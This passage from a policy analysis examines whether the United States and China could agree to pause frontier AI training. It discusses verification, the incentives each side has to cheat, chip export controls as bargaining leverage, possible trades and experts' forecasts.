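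Governments could lower the limit every year, or enforce the research ban that Scher and colleagues want. Lowering the limit would eventually catch ordinary commercial models. Enforcing the ban would be harder than policing data centers, because an engineer can develop a better algorithm with few chips and leave with it memorized. An agreement to stop for a year or two therefore looks much easier to verify than one lasting a decade. Unfortunately, a long pause cannot work without China, whereas the United States might manage a year of delay alone.

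### What each side would gain by cheating

China would need better verification of a pause than the United States would. If both countries promise to stop, but one secretly continues at a quarter of its normal speed and escapes detection for a year, it gains three months. A six-month American lead would shrink to three months if China cheated and grow to nine if the United States did. The United States could therefore discover a Chinese breach and still be ahead, while China would discover an American one and be further behind. Yet China, as the weaker side, may also have more reason to keep inspectors out.

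Inspectors can only report a breach, so an agreement also needs a penalty for it. The simplest penalty is for the other side to resume training, but this punishes the cheating government only if it values the pause. A government that thought the extinction warnings were nonsense would see little loss in the pause ending. Trade penalties would work even on that government, if it had something to lose from them.

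Kumari reports that Amodei would accept an agreement if verification were strong, or if the agreement were so limited that cheating could not give either side an existential military advantage. He lists possible agreements, starting with bans on a few dangerous uses of AI. More ambitious ones would cover tests for acute dangers, a global standards body and perhaps a limit on how fast AI may improve itself. He considers a broad limit on the pace of AI development much harder to achieve because the incentive to break it could be enormous.

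Almost any agreement on testing would meet his second condition, since a country that skipped a test would gain little. But if self-improvement works as he fears, secretly breaching a limit on it could quickly produce a large advantage, so such a limit would need nearly as much verification as a pause.

### Chips as a bargaining problem

Beijing's main objection is that Washington asks for cooperation on safety while denying China advanced chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted in an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, thinks each country wants "to make sure the other side cannot establish a tech chokepoint over them". A pause that left the chip controls in place would let the United States keep its chokepoint. If the pause ended after three years, American companies would resume with far more computing power than Chinese ones, and China would have given up three years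 in which it might have caught up.

American supporters of export controls reply that chips are the reason China would bargain at all. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that China "meaningfully lags only on compute". *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends that Washington extend its lead to gain more time to manage the risks and more leverage in international negotiations. It also calls for faster work on verification technology, so that governments that distrust each other could make a deal. Amodei also wants the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls".

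The reply is reasonable, since a country with no lead and no control over chips would have little to offer Beijing and much to fear from a breach. But leverage produces a deal only if the country that has it is willing to trade it. Chip controls may gain the United States time, but they give China no reason to accept inspectors if Washington means to keep the controls whatever China agrees to.

A growing American lead could also make China either more or less willing to pause. The Decoder reported on an analysis, cited by Anthropic, that projected Huawei's total computing capacity at only 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Chinese leaders who believed this might prefer a pause now to a worse bargain later, but if they trust their own chipmakers to do better, they will wait. Bauschard points to a more dangerous response, which FP Analytics described in a March 2025 report.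 If Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AI that matches humans, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

In one possible trade, China would stop frontier training and open its large data centers to inspectors, and in return the United States would let Chinese companies have more chips for running existing models. This resembles the bargain that Stafford and Trager analyzed, in which the side that is behind gives up a dangerous technology and receives other benefits. Washington could punish cheating by stopping deliveries. The danger for the United States is that China could collect the chips and then leave the agreement.

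Small deliveries, each made after a successful round of inspections, would limit that loss. Another option would be to license more Chinese use of data centers in third countries, which the November 2026 rule already regulates. Inspectors could work there without entering China, and the operator could cut off access within hours. This would leave the United States in control of the chokepoint, which Washington would like and Beijing would probably dislike.

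A frontier pause might suit China commercially. Data relayed by Kumari suggest that some Chinese models can handle about 75 percent of the engineering tasks in one company's sample at around a fifth of the cost of American models, which are still better at the most complex work. If nobody could release a more capable model, price would matter more, and American companies would lose some of the advantage of being first. Lee, whom MyJoyOnline also quotes, thinks China could gain enormous influence by making capable AI "cheap, open and ubiquitous" even if America led at the frontier. A joint pause could therefore seem as unfair to American companies as to Beijing, which might object that it preserved the American lead.

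The form of an agreement would matter too. Xi said in July that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country". In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A treaty run by the United Nations would therefore be hard for Trump to sign. He might find a two-country deal easier, since he announced "joint guardrails" with Xi a day after that speech, and Scher and colleagues' coalition could begin with just those two countries.

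### Forecasts of an agreement

Specialists who follow the talks have been more willing to predict small steps than to estimate the odds of a pause. None of the specialists VOA interviewed before the Shenzhen summit gave a probability for an agreement to limit capabilities. They did not expect the two governments to discuss comprehensive rules for AI, and thought that exchanging information about recent incidents and safety practices would make the meeting a success. Melanie Sisson of Brookings expected no major breakthrough, and the published results did not include one.

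Scher and colleagues acknowledged in November 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist. That judgment is a year out of date, since they wrote before the attack on Hugging Face and the two governments' agreement to an incident channel. Lifland, writing in December 2026, still thinks negotiation is worth trying very hard, but if it fails, he thinks the United States should look for ways to slow China down.
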